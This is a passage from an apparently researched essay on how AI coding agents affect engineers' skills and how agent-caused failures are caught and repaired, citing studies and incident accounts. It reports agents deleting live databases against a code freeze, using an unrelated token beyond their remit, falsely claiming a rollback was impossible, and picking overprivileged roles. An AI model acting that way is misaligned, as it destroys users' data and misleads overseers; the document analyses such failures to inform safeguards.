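These three claims need different evidence. To show skill loss, researchers would have to test the same engineers without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar engineers who used it less. To show that newcomers fail to learn, they would have to randomly assign some learners to use AI and later test all the learners without it. To show that people lose knowledge of a codebase, they would have to compare how well people answer questions about a program they had delegated to AI and one they had written. People could know less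 about the delegated program even if their general skills had not declined.

### Learning a new library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the best-known experiment on acquiring skills, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, writing a timer that kept counting while other functions ran and writing a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half could use a chat assistant that had access to their code and would write the whole solution on request. All participants could search the web.

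Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper describes the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is 15%. The AI group had not been significantly faster on average in the earlier task, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown by question type in advance. A plausible explanation is that the median participant without AI ran into three errors while working and had to resolve them, whereas the median AI user ran into one.

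Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
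| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

Weighted by group size, these scores average 51%, which implies that participants without AI averaged around 67%. The 12 people in the bottom half of the table averaged 69%, so they seem to have learned about as much as those without AI.

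However, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better prepared from the start. The groups were also small, with two to seven people each. The table therefore can't show that changing their prompts would help people learn more.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how a junior programmer becomes a senior one. More than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, the session lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less from the user, but they did not test an agent.

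### Similar and contrary results

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar gap among beginners. They gave 55 computer science students three short C programming tasks, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but did worse on a quiz about the work immediately afterwards, scoring 41% against 53%. Two days later, the quiz scores were 39% and 52%. Neither group forgot much, so the gap probably arose during the work. Some questions covered details of the students' own solutions, so the quiz measured knowledge of that code as well as general learning.

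Not every programming study finds harm. Bergh and colleagues describe an early experiment in which AI help with writing Python made no significant difference to what novices retained, either immediately or a week later.

The clearest contrary result comes from outside programming. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who were not on a test taken without AI, and 3.9 points higher a week later. About 61% of those who used AI treated it as a tutor, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. The students who had AI write for them submitted better essays on the day but had lost that advantage by the following week.

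The difference in how people used AI partly explains why these findings differ from Shen and Tamkin's, since half of the AI users in their table handed the coding or debugging to the AI. The subject may matter too. A good explanation of gene editing contains most of what a test on it covers, but people seem to learn debugging by getting stuck and working out why, and an assistant takes away that practice.

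Good results with AI can hide a lack of learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant, which the researchers removed without warning for the last three problems. Those who had used the assistant did worse on these three and were less persistent than those who had not. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI overstated what they could do alone soon afterwards. A manager who judges a junior engineer by finished changes made with AI would likewise have difficulty telling what the engineer has learned.

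Whether junior developers learn on the job may depend more on their employer than on them. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites a study by Feng, Yun and Wang in which junior developers alternated between relying on AI too much and avoiding it out of caution. Company policy had more influence than their own preferences on how much control they had over the work.

### Do experienced programmers get worse?

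There is very little evidence on this. No published study seems to have measured experienced programmers' unaided skill before and after a long period of using AI. The closest longitudinal study, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), surveyed 95 professional engineers twice, six months apart. The engineers reported how they thought AI affected their work but were not tested on what they could do without it.

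*Beyond Code* (2025) used a temporary national ban on ChatGPT to study what happens when programmers lose access. Novices' productivity on GitHub fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while more experienced programmers showed no significant change. The novices' drop doesn't necessarily mean they had lost skills, since it could also come from disrupted routines or from skills they never had. The experienced programmers' steady output is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that they were still good at finding faults.

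Engineers report losing skills or fear that they will. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its technical staff and interviewed 53. The staff estimated that they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reported that some worried their skills were deteriorating, including the technical skills they needed to supervise Claude. Bainbridge had predicted the same problem for plant operators. The staff used Claude most often to fix errors and learn about the codebase, both of which are practice a reviewer would want to keep.

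These reports are weak evidence of skill loss, but they are a reason to test for it. Someone can feel rusty and recover within a day, or lose an ability without noticing because they never have to use it. Contractor and Reyes also cite some evidence of the opposite effect in another profession. In a study by Autor and colleagues, senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, though junior lawyers did not.

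### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The closest field evidence on experienced people comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. AI detection systems mark suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after.

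*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that did not use AI. A change in the mix of patients, the time of year or some other trend could explain part of the fall. For example, if doctors began to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas.

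A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% afterward, with three improving and three getting worse. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but their rate afterward did not differ significantly from their starting rate.

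The Norwegian results are precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely among the experienced doctors, but a drop of about five percentage points is still possible. Using AI had not significantly changed how many polyps these doctors found, so they may never have come to depend on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who get used to on-screen markers may search less thoroughly when there are none, then go back to searching as they did before once they stop using AI entirely. In that case, the Polish result would be closer to complacency than to skill loss.

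The colonoscopy system only points things out and the doctor still does the procedure, so its closest equivalent in software is an AI reviewer that marks suspicious lines. The Polish study gives some reason to expect that engineers who usually have an AI reviewer will find fewer faults when it is unavailable. It is weaker evidence about engineers whose agents write the code. They give up much more practice than the doctors did, so they could lose more skill, over a period much longer than three months. Spotting a growth on video is also a different skill from working out what a program does.

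### Knowing code that somebody else typed

There is stronger evidence that people know less about a program when AI has written it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java program by hand, write another with a chatbot, and read only a description of a third. The researchers then planted four faults in each participant's own two programs and five in a ready-made version of the third, and asked participants to find them without help.

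| | Wrote it themselves | Wrote it with a chatbot | Had not seen it before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Marked lines that were not faulty | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Finds that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | Not applicable |

Participants missed about 74% more faults in the program they had written with AI than in their own (20% against 11.5%). They still did much better than with unfamiliar code, so people learn something about a program by prompting an AI and fitting its output together. The chatbot also cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to 14 and a half, saving far more time than the extra half-minute they spent searching for faults. For programs this small, using the chatbot may be worthwhile if somebody else catches the additional faults.

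The colleague who reviews a change is usually in the position described in the right-hand column, whoever wrote the change. AI mainly affects what the author knows, and an author who uses an agent may know less than these participants did. Reviewers would normally ask the author about an odd line, and an on-call engineer would phone the author during an incident.

People appear to know less about their code when they build it with an agent than with a chatbot. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The agent users finished sooner and their programs were more accurate, but they scored much lower on questions about what was in their code and what it did.

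Everyone then had to add three features using the limited chatbot. The agent users started with better programs but did not do significantly better. Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that the difficulty of extending a program the agent users didn't understand cancelled out the advantage of starting with a sound one.

Code can work even when its author doesn't understand it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) followed ten experienced developers using Copilot. One passed 112 of 136 tests but couldn't explain the solution, while another passed only 31 and explained it well. For the other eight, test performance matched understanding.

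All of these studies tested individuals on code they had just finished. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) focuses more on teams and uses "cognitive debt" to mean the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. Storey notes that no single developer ever understood all of a large system, so a team needs enough people who understand enough of it to change it safely. An experiment with one short program can't measure whether a team has that understanding.

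Practitioners describe a larger problem of teams not understanding their own code, though nobody has measured its size. Interviewees in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that agents produced code faster than people could understand it, and that teams sometimes knowingly put off understanding code that worked. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis et al., 2026) found reports that this lack of understanding, or cognitive debt, can build up unnoticed and later make debugging harder.

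### Has the skill that matters changed?

One counterargument is that engineers no longer need the skills they are losing. Few programmers today can write the machine instructions that their code turns into, and software is no worse for it. If agents write the code, people need to be good at specifying what they want and judging what they get. Vella and Blincoe call this "supervisory engineering work", which covers directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produces.

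The reply is right about some skills, such as remembering the exact form of a command, which matters less when an agent can supply it. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz for much the same reason, but that choice makes their result harder to dismiss. The quiz tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to judge an agent's work, and those who had used AI did worse.

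Knowing how to program also still seems to help people judge code. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated themselves better programmers found the planted faults faster, while practice with AI tools made no significant difference. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users who had scored higher on a web programming quiz understood their programs better. Everyone in these studies had learned to program in roughly the traditional way, so the studies can't show whether people could become good judges of code without learning to write it by hand.

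A stronger reply is that these tests are unrealistic because they take the AI away. A real reviewer can ask a model to explain a function or look for mistakes. That helps when the reviewer knows what to ask and can tell a good answer from one that only sounds plausible. Otherwise, they are relying on a second AI system to check the first, which may be reasonable but is no longer human oversight in any useful sense.

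With the two-second setting, someone who knows about payments but never programs could ask what happens when a bank takes five seconds to answer. But realising that a setting changed for a test also governs the live service takes knowledge of the codebase, and repairing the damage quickly takes even more. No one has yet tested whether people trained mainly to specify and test software, with little practice in writing it, catch as many planted faults as conventionally trained programmers. The reply would be convincing if they did.

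### What might preserve the skills

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* says that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom, so companies have little evidence to guide them. The most direct experimental evidence supports limiting how much code the AI writes. Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned students to the agent or the limited chatbot, and those who had to assemble the code themselves understood it much better. However, they were slower and less accurate on the first task, and they found the chatbot less helpful. Given these drawbacks, a company would struggle to persuade engineers to give up agents, except perhaps for code that somebody must be able to repair quickly.

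Having the agent explain its work takes less effort, but the results are mixed. The agent in the same study summarised what it had done and showed its edits for review, yet its users still understood less. The six people who asked it to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, slightly below the 65% of those who pasted in the task description, though they may have asked because they were confused. People who accepted edits one file at a time scored 78%, compared with 62% for those who had edits accepted automatically, but they also knew more about web programming beforehand.

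Explanations may work better as part of a lesson. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 learners to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot acting as a teacher, or a structured environment where they also ran and debugged code. The structured environment produced the largest gains among both weaker and stronger learners, though each comparison involved only 7 to 11 people per group. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested AI-written walkthroughs of how a program runs. The walkthroughs improved students' immediate results at Delft University of Technology but had no overall effect at a second university, so the benefit may depend on the course.

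Better displays might improve reviewers' knowledge of the codebase. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interface that draws an agent-written project as a graph. Oertel and colleagues report that it shifted the attention of 16 developers towards how the parts of a project relate to each other. A reviewer of the payment change would have needed that kind of knowledge, but a study this small can't show whether the graph helps people catch faults.

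Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy for skill loss, but nobody seems to have tested it on working programmers. Getting people to comply could be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot after explicit warnings. Some developers limit their AI use voluntarily. Seven of those Oertel and colleagues interviewed avoided AI when learning something new or working on hobby projects, and seven asked it for only small pieces of code at a time. Typing out the AI's code by hand probably doesn't help, since participants in Shen and Tamkin's study who did so scored no better than those who pasted it.

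People may also learn more if they know they will have to work without help later. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants, in which handing part of a task to a tool improved people's immediate performance but worsened their results on a surprise memory test. When participants knew the test was coming, the harm almost disappeared, even though they still had to use the tool. Oertel and colleagues and Balepur and colleagues did not tell participants about their comprehension tests in advance, so they may have measured how little people learn when they expect never to need the code again. An engineer who will be on call for a change, or who must explain it to a colleague before merging it, has a reason to study it that those participants lacked.

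## Which hard interventions remain, and who can make them?

Most interventions in an agent's work, such as refusing a command, asking for a revision or reverting the latest change, are simple for anyone who is paying attention. An intervention is hard when it needs a diagnosis that the code generator has failed to make, or when someone must intervene in a live system under time pressure. In the payment example, the hard part is tracing the triple charges to the waiting time, which the agent shortened for a test, while the service is still charging customers. Setting it back to thirty seconds is easy.

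Nobody seems to have counted hard interventions. The nearest figure for live systems is the 0.17% of changes that caused an incident in Abreu and colleagues' data from Meta, and a quick revert may have ended some of those incidents without any diagnosis. For work in progress, the closest measure is the share of sessions that did not reach even partial success in Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code, which was about 23% for users whom a language model rated as novices at the task and 8% or 9% for those it rated as intermediate or better. This measure is also imperfect because it leaves out sessions that a person rescued and may include tasks that nobody could have completed.

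### Sessions that go wrong

Anthropic looked separately at sessions whose transcripts contained strong evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions: verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| All sessions: at least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
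| Troubled sessions: verified success | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions: at least partial success | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions: abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (everyone except novices) |

A session counts as a verified success if a model classified the user's goal as achieved and found firm evidence for it, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's confirmation. A session counts as abandoned if it failed without producing any code. The comparisons control for the type, subject and estimated value of the work, the month, and whether the user had a software-related job.

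Expertise makes a bigger relative difference when a session runs into trouble. Experts reached verified success just over twice as often as novices across all sessions, and almost four times as often in troubled ones. Still, 85% of the experts' troubled sessions fell short of verified success, although in most of those the user got part of what they wanted.

Anthropic does not report how many sessions ran into trouble, but its failure rates imply an upper limit. Novices failed in 23% of all sessions and 40% of troubled ones, so even if every failure came in a troubled session, at most about 58% of their sessions were troubled (0.23 ÷ 0.40). For users rated intermediate or better, the limit is a little under half. Trouble could therefore be fairly common, and much of it may need no hard intervention, since an agent can often repair a failed test on its own.

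### How much knowledge a rescue takes

Most of the benefit of expertise comes from moving beyond the novice level. In troubled sessions, the rate of at least partial success is 20 percentage points higher for intermediates than for novices, but at most one point higher for experts than for intermediates.

A plausible reason is that the agent can already program and mainly lacks facts about the task. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a set of accounts must satisfy. The accountant can tell the agent that a month-end total is wrong, and the agent can look for the faulty line. Success rates by occupation fit this explanation, since people in software-related jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in about 26%. If this explanation is right, a company gains more by giving novices a competent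 colleague to ask than by having its best specialist supervise people who are already competent.

However, an average can hide the cases where deep expertise matters most. Suppose that 2% of troubled sessions contain a fault that no intermediate user can diagnose but half of experts can. The experts' success rate would be only one percentage point higher, which is consistent with the data, and that 2% could include the faults that later bring down a live system. Anthropic could not check this because it followed each session only to its end.

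The ratings of expertise also depend partly on how the session went. The model judged expertise from the same transcript, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. A user who asks for tests looks more expert and is more likely to get the passing tests that count as verification, so some of the gap between novices and others may come from the method. Abandoning a session can also be sensible, such as when the user restarts with a better instruction, and the figures do not separate this from giving up.

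### A deletion during a code freeze

When a live system fails, the damage can continue while people look for the cause. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a software business community, was building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and hosts programs. By SaaStr's account, after nine days of work, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

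Nobody had approved the deletion. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the agent had direct access to the live database, so those instructions were the only safeguard against changes. SaaStr admits that its team had never imagined that the app's development and live versions shared one database.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin nevertheless recovered the data manually. The Stack quotes Replit documentation saying that a rollback includes database changes. The hard part of the recovery was therefore doubting the agent's claim, which takes no programming skill. SaaStr calls the false statement deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could by itself explain the error.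 SaaStr does not say how long the recovery took.

Replit accepted that its product was at fault. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that a planning mode could enforce a freeze.

### An expert who let the command run

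*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) is the most detailed account of a live failure. It describes how Claude Code deleted the systems behind DataTalks.Club, a course platform that held two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev, who blames himself for the failure, managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from configuration files. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists what it has already built, and uses it to determine what to create or delete.

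Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the same setup. Claude advised keeping the two apart, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026, he let the agent run Terraform on a new computer. When he noticed it creating many resources that should already have existed, he stopped it and asked why. The agent replied, correctly, that Terraform had no record of any existing resources. The state file, which holds that record, was still on his old computer. Grigorev cancelled the operation and told the agent to delete the few duplicates Terraform had already made.

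Up to this point Grigorev had intervened well. While the agent worked, he copied the old state file across, and he did not notice when the agent replaced the current one with it. The agent then said it would remove the duplicates with Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes everything listed in the state file, and that file now described the live platform. Grigorev thought this was logical and did not stop it. By about 11 p.m. the database, the servers and all the backups he could see were gone.

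Recovery took about 24 hours and depended on staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company that hosted the platform. Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. AWS replied about 40 minutes after he sent the details, and its staff found a backup that he could not see from his own account. After a call of 40 to 60 minutes, they passed the problem to an internal team, which restored the data the following evening. Grigorev rebuilt the rest of the platform while he waited.

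In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says that he teaches Terraform and knows the project well enough to change it if somebody woke him at night. The one thing he didn't know was that the list had changed between two commands, and he could have learned this by reading what the second command was going to delete. He now has the agent produce a plan, reads it and runs the commands himself.

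### A token with too much power

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a test copy of the system) when it ran into a problem with a login credential. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a token (a password for programs) that it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

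Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. Creating it was the only human approval involved. The newest backup he could use was three months old, so he spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. The company eventually recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

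Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Crane says all of Railway's tokens had full permissions, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but Railway had not made the choice obvious.

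### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon disputes newspaper accounts of two sets of failures. The first was an interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people said that it lasted 13 hours, and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon calls the interruption brief and blames a misconfigured role, a set of access permissions. It says the failure affected one service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

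Both accounts can be true, because a role with too much access lets an agent or a person carry out a bad decision. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. Neither account describes how engineers restored the service, so the length of the outage is the only clue to how hard the repair was.

The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four severe incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor until someone removed the phrase. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that it had inferred from an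 outdated internal wiki.

The figures that NDTV takes from Business Insider suggest that AI was not the main cause of the losses. On 2 March, Amazon's site showed wrong delivery times and the company lost 120,000 orders. Its AI assistant Q was named as one cause. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a change without the formal approval process. If the 2 March incident is the one that Amazon attributes to bad advice, AI played no part in the 5 March outage, when Amazon lost about fifty times as many orders.

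The engineer made an error of commission by following the bad advice. A rule that a person must make every change would not have prevented the error, because a person made this change. Amazon afterwards tightened approvals on about 335 critical systems for 90 days, though it denies introducing approval rules specifically for AI-assisted work.

### Who had the means to repair the damage

These incidents are not a fair sample. People publicise dramatic failures, customers have a reason to blame their suppliers, and suppliers have a reason to blame user error. Failures that an engineer quietly fixed in ten minutes are missing.

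The two best-documented cases show that skill may not be enough. Grigorev and Crane each found out quickly what the agent had deleted, but only employees of the hosting companies could restore the surviving copies. Lemkin was able to recover his data himself, but the agent's false statement nearly stopped him from trying. Permissions also limit who can help within a customer's own team. According to Replit's current documentation, a colleague with read-only access cannot restore a database, so one who noticed a loss would need someone else to restore it.

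People also had almost no time to stop the agents. Someone watching the agent at PocketOS would have had at most nine seconds once the deletion began. The realistic chances to intervene came earlier, when somebody created a token or let two systems share a database, and later, during the recovery. Bainbridge's advice to rely on automatic protection when a failure unfolds within seconds fits these commands well.

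### Why a small configuration edit can spread so far

Configuration contributed to several of these failures, through a state file at DataTalks.Club and an access role at AWS. It is dangerous mainly because changes to it can spread so fast. Organisations often release new code a few servers at a time, but many systems read their settings from one shared place so that staff can change them quickly. In an emergency, this lets an engineer switch off a faulty feature everywhere within a minute, but a wrong value can reach every server just as quickly.

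Accounts of the Amazon outages agree more on how widely a fault could spread than on AI's role. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of the Business Insider report, lists changes with a large "blast radius" (how much damage a fault can do) and weak safeguards in control planes, which manage other systems and send them their settings. In its public statement, Amazon concedes that its systems let one team's mistake have a broader impact than it should have.

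Tests cover configuration poorly, because they usually check whether code behaves correctly under settings chosen for the test. Whether a setting is right often depends on things outside the program, such as how slowly a particular bank replies. Settings also interact, and a team will test only a few of the 1,024 combinations that ten on/off options produce. Infrastructure is even harder to test, because the surest way to check that a configuration produces a working network is to build the network.

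A preview can partly replace a test. Terraform's "plan" command lists what Terraform will create, change or delete, much as a diff shows changes to code. In Grigorev's case, an implausible list of new resources revealed the first mistake. The second was missed because nobody checked a list of deletions before the agent carried them out.

### Getting time back

Validation means checking a setting automatically before any machine uses it. It can reject a word where the system expects a number, or a waiting time of minus two seconds. The payment service's two-second waiting time would pass both checks. A rule that the waiting time must exceed the slowest bank's usual reply time would have caught it, but someone has to know about slow banks to write that rule. Validation is therefore best at catching problems that a person has already diagnosed.

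Staged rollout limits the damage while people look for faults that validation missed. Suppose the example shop handles 10,000 payments an hour and 1% go to slow banks. The faulty setting would overcharge 100 customers an hour if it were released to all payments, but only one an hour if it were released to one payment in a hundred. If engineers took three hours to notice the fault, the staged release would overcharge three customers instead of 300.

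That gain depends on what the engineers measure. One extra failed payment an hour among a hundred looks like ordinary variation, and if nobody recognises it before the shop widens the release, the staging achieves little. Duplicate charges are a better signal because there are normally close to none, so even one is worth investigating. If the fault took a hundred times as long to notice in the small release, it would harm as many customers as in the full release.

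Rollback often lets engineers stop the damage before they understand it, but it cannot restore deleted data unless a copy survived the deletion. Railway's 48-hour delay lets somebody cancel a deletion before the data is lost. Railway also lets users group infrastructure changes and review them together before any take effect, much as they would review a code change.

Backups give the same kind of protection only if they work. Grigorev had assumed his would survive and had never fully tested a restoration. An automated job now creates a new database from the latest backup every night, runs a simple query to check that it is usable, and keeps it ready to take over. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and stored extra backups that Terraform does not control. An agent with enough permissions could still remove the deletion protection, but the extra step gives a person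 or an automatic check another chance to stop it.

### What agents do to build and infrastructure files

Agents change deployment settings much less often than other files. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied 8,031 agent-written changes to files in YAML, a common format for settings. Files that control automatic building, testing and deployment accounted for 3.25% of what the agents changed, ranging from 2.01% for Codex to 4.83% for Devin.

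Projects merged 67.8% of the changes that touched these files and 71.8% of the others. Across 99,930 automatic runs, builds succeeded about equally often with and without such edits (75.6% and 74.9%). Ghaleb concludes that the agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. These figures are reasonable evidence for build files, since a broken one tends to fail straight away, but much weaker evidence for settings that matter only in a live system. The payment change, for example, passed its tests, so it would have counted as a success.

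Infrastructure as code means files, such as Terraform's, that define servers, networks and access permissions. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, compared 349,156 changes to such files in 49,241 GitHub repositories. Agents' changes were about four times as large as people's and more often altered core parts of the infrastructure. Projects merged 87.4% of agent changes where the agent's use was not openly disclosed, and 78.9% of people's changes. Within the same repositories, however, the merge rate for these agent changes was 4 percentage points lower than for people's. The agents' higher overall rate therefore seems to come from projects that merge most changes.

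Barrak and colleagues also looked for features that make infrastructure harder to maintain. A missing "remote state", meaning that Terraform's list of existing resources is not in shared storage, was among the most common. Grigorev's trouble started with this condition. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 945 build files in 387 agent-written changes and found outdated dependencies, missing error handling and passwords written directly into files. Agents also removed some existing problems. A password or token in a file is a larger risk now that agents can search for one and use it, as happened at PocketOS.

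It is unclear whether people review these changes more carefully. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) studied changes that, like the payment change, alter a program and its deployment settings together. In the AIDev dataset, the median time to merge an agent's change was about 13 hours longer, or 3.24 times as long, when the change included infrastructure. That implies a rise from roughly 6 hours to 19.

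| Share of changes that got a review | Without infrastructure | With infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Agent-written, AIDev | 47.5% | 53.1% |
| Agent-written, MOSAIC-3M | 52.5% | 36.2% |

In one of the two datasets, agents' changes are a little more likely to be reviewed if they touch infrastructure, but in the other, nearly two-thirds of agents' infrastructure changes get no review. Different mixes of projects or agents might explain the difference. Until someone finds out, a team should not assume that a change will be reviewed just because it touches a risky file.

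### Are hard interventions getting rarer or harder?

In Anthropic's June study, the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Part of the drop came from growth in writing and data analysis, which rose from about 10% of sessions to 20%. Excluding those sessions, the share devoted to fixing code still fell from about 37% to 24%.

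The number of fixing sessions may have grown even though their share fell. It would have grown if total use rose by more than 74% over the period (33 ÷ 19 ≈ 1.74), but Anthropic does not publish the total. The same is true of live systems. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. If the proportion that causes incidents stayed the same, the company would have 3.1 times as many incidents, and the proportion would have to fall by about two-thirds to keep the number constant. On-call engineers could therefore spend more of their week on interventions even if a smaller proportion of changes needed one.

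There is little evidence that the remaining interventions are getting harder. Anthropic estimated what each session's task would cost on a freelance marketplace. The estimated price of fixing tasks rose by about 32% over the seven months, less than that of building tasks (43%) or operating tasks (34%). A higher price may also reflect a longer job rather than a more obscure fault. A better reason to expect harder cases is that agents resolve the easy ones first. The people who handle the rest will then have had less practice, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

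Automated checks already make some interventions that a person would probably be too slow to make. In its August announcement, Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode's classifier blocked inside the company. In the first, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the second, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full control of the account. In the third, Claude tried to publish a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

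Anthropic selected these examples, so they do not show how often the classifier fails. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting. The successes are also all refusals, which only required the classifier to recognise that an action was dangerous or went beyond the request. That is easier than finding out why a live system has failed.

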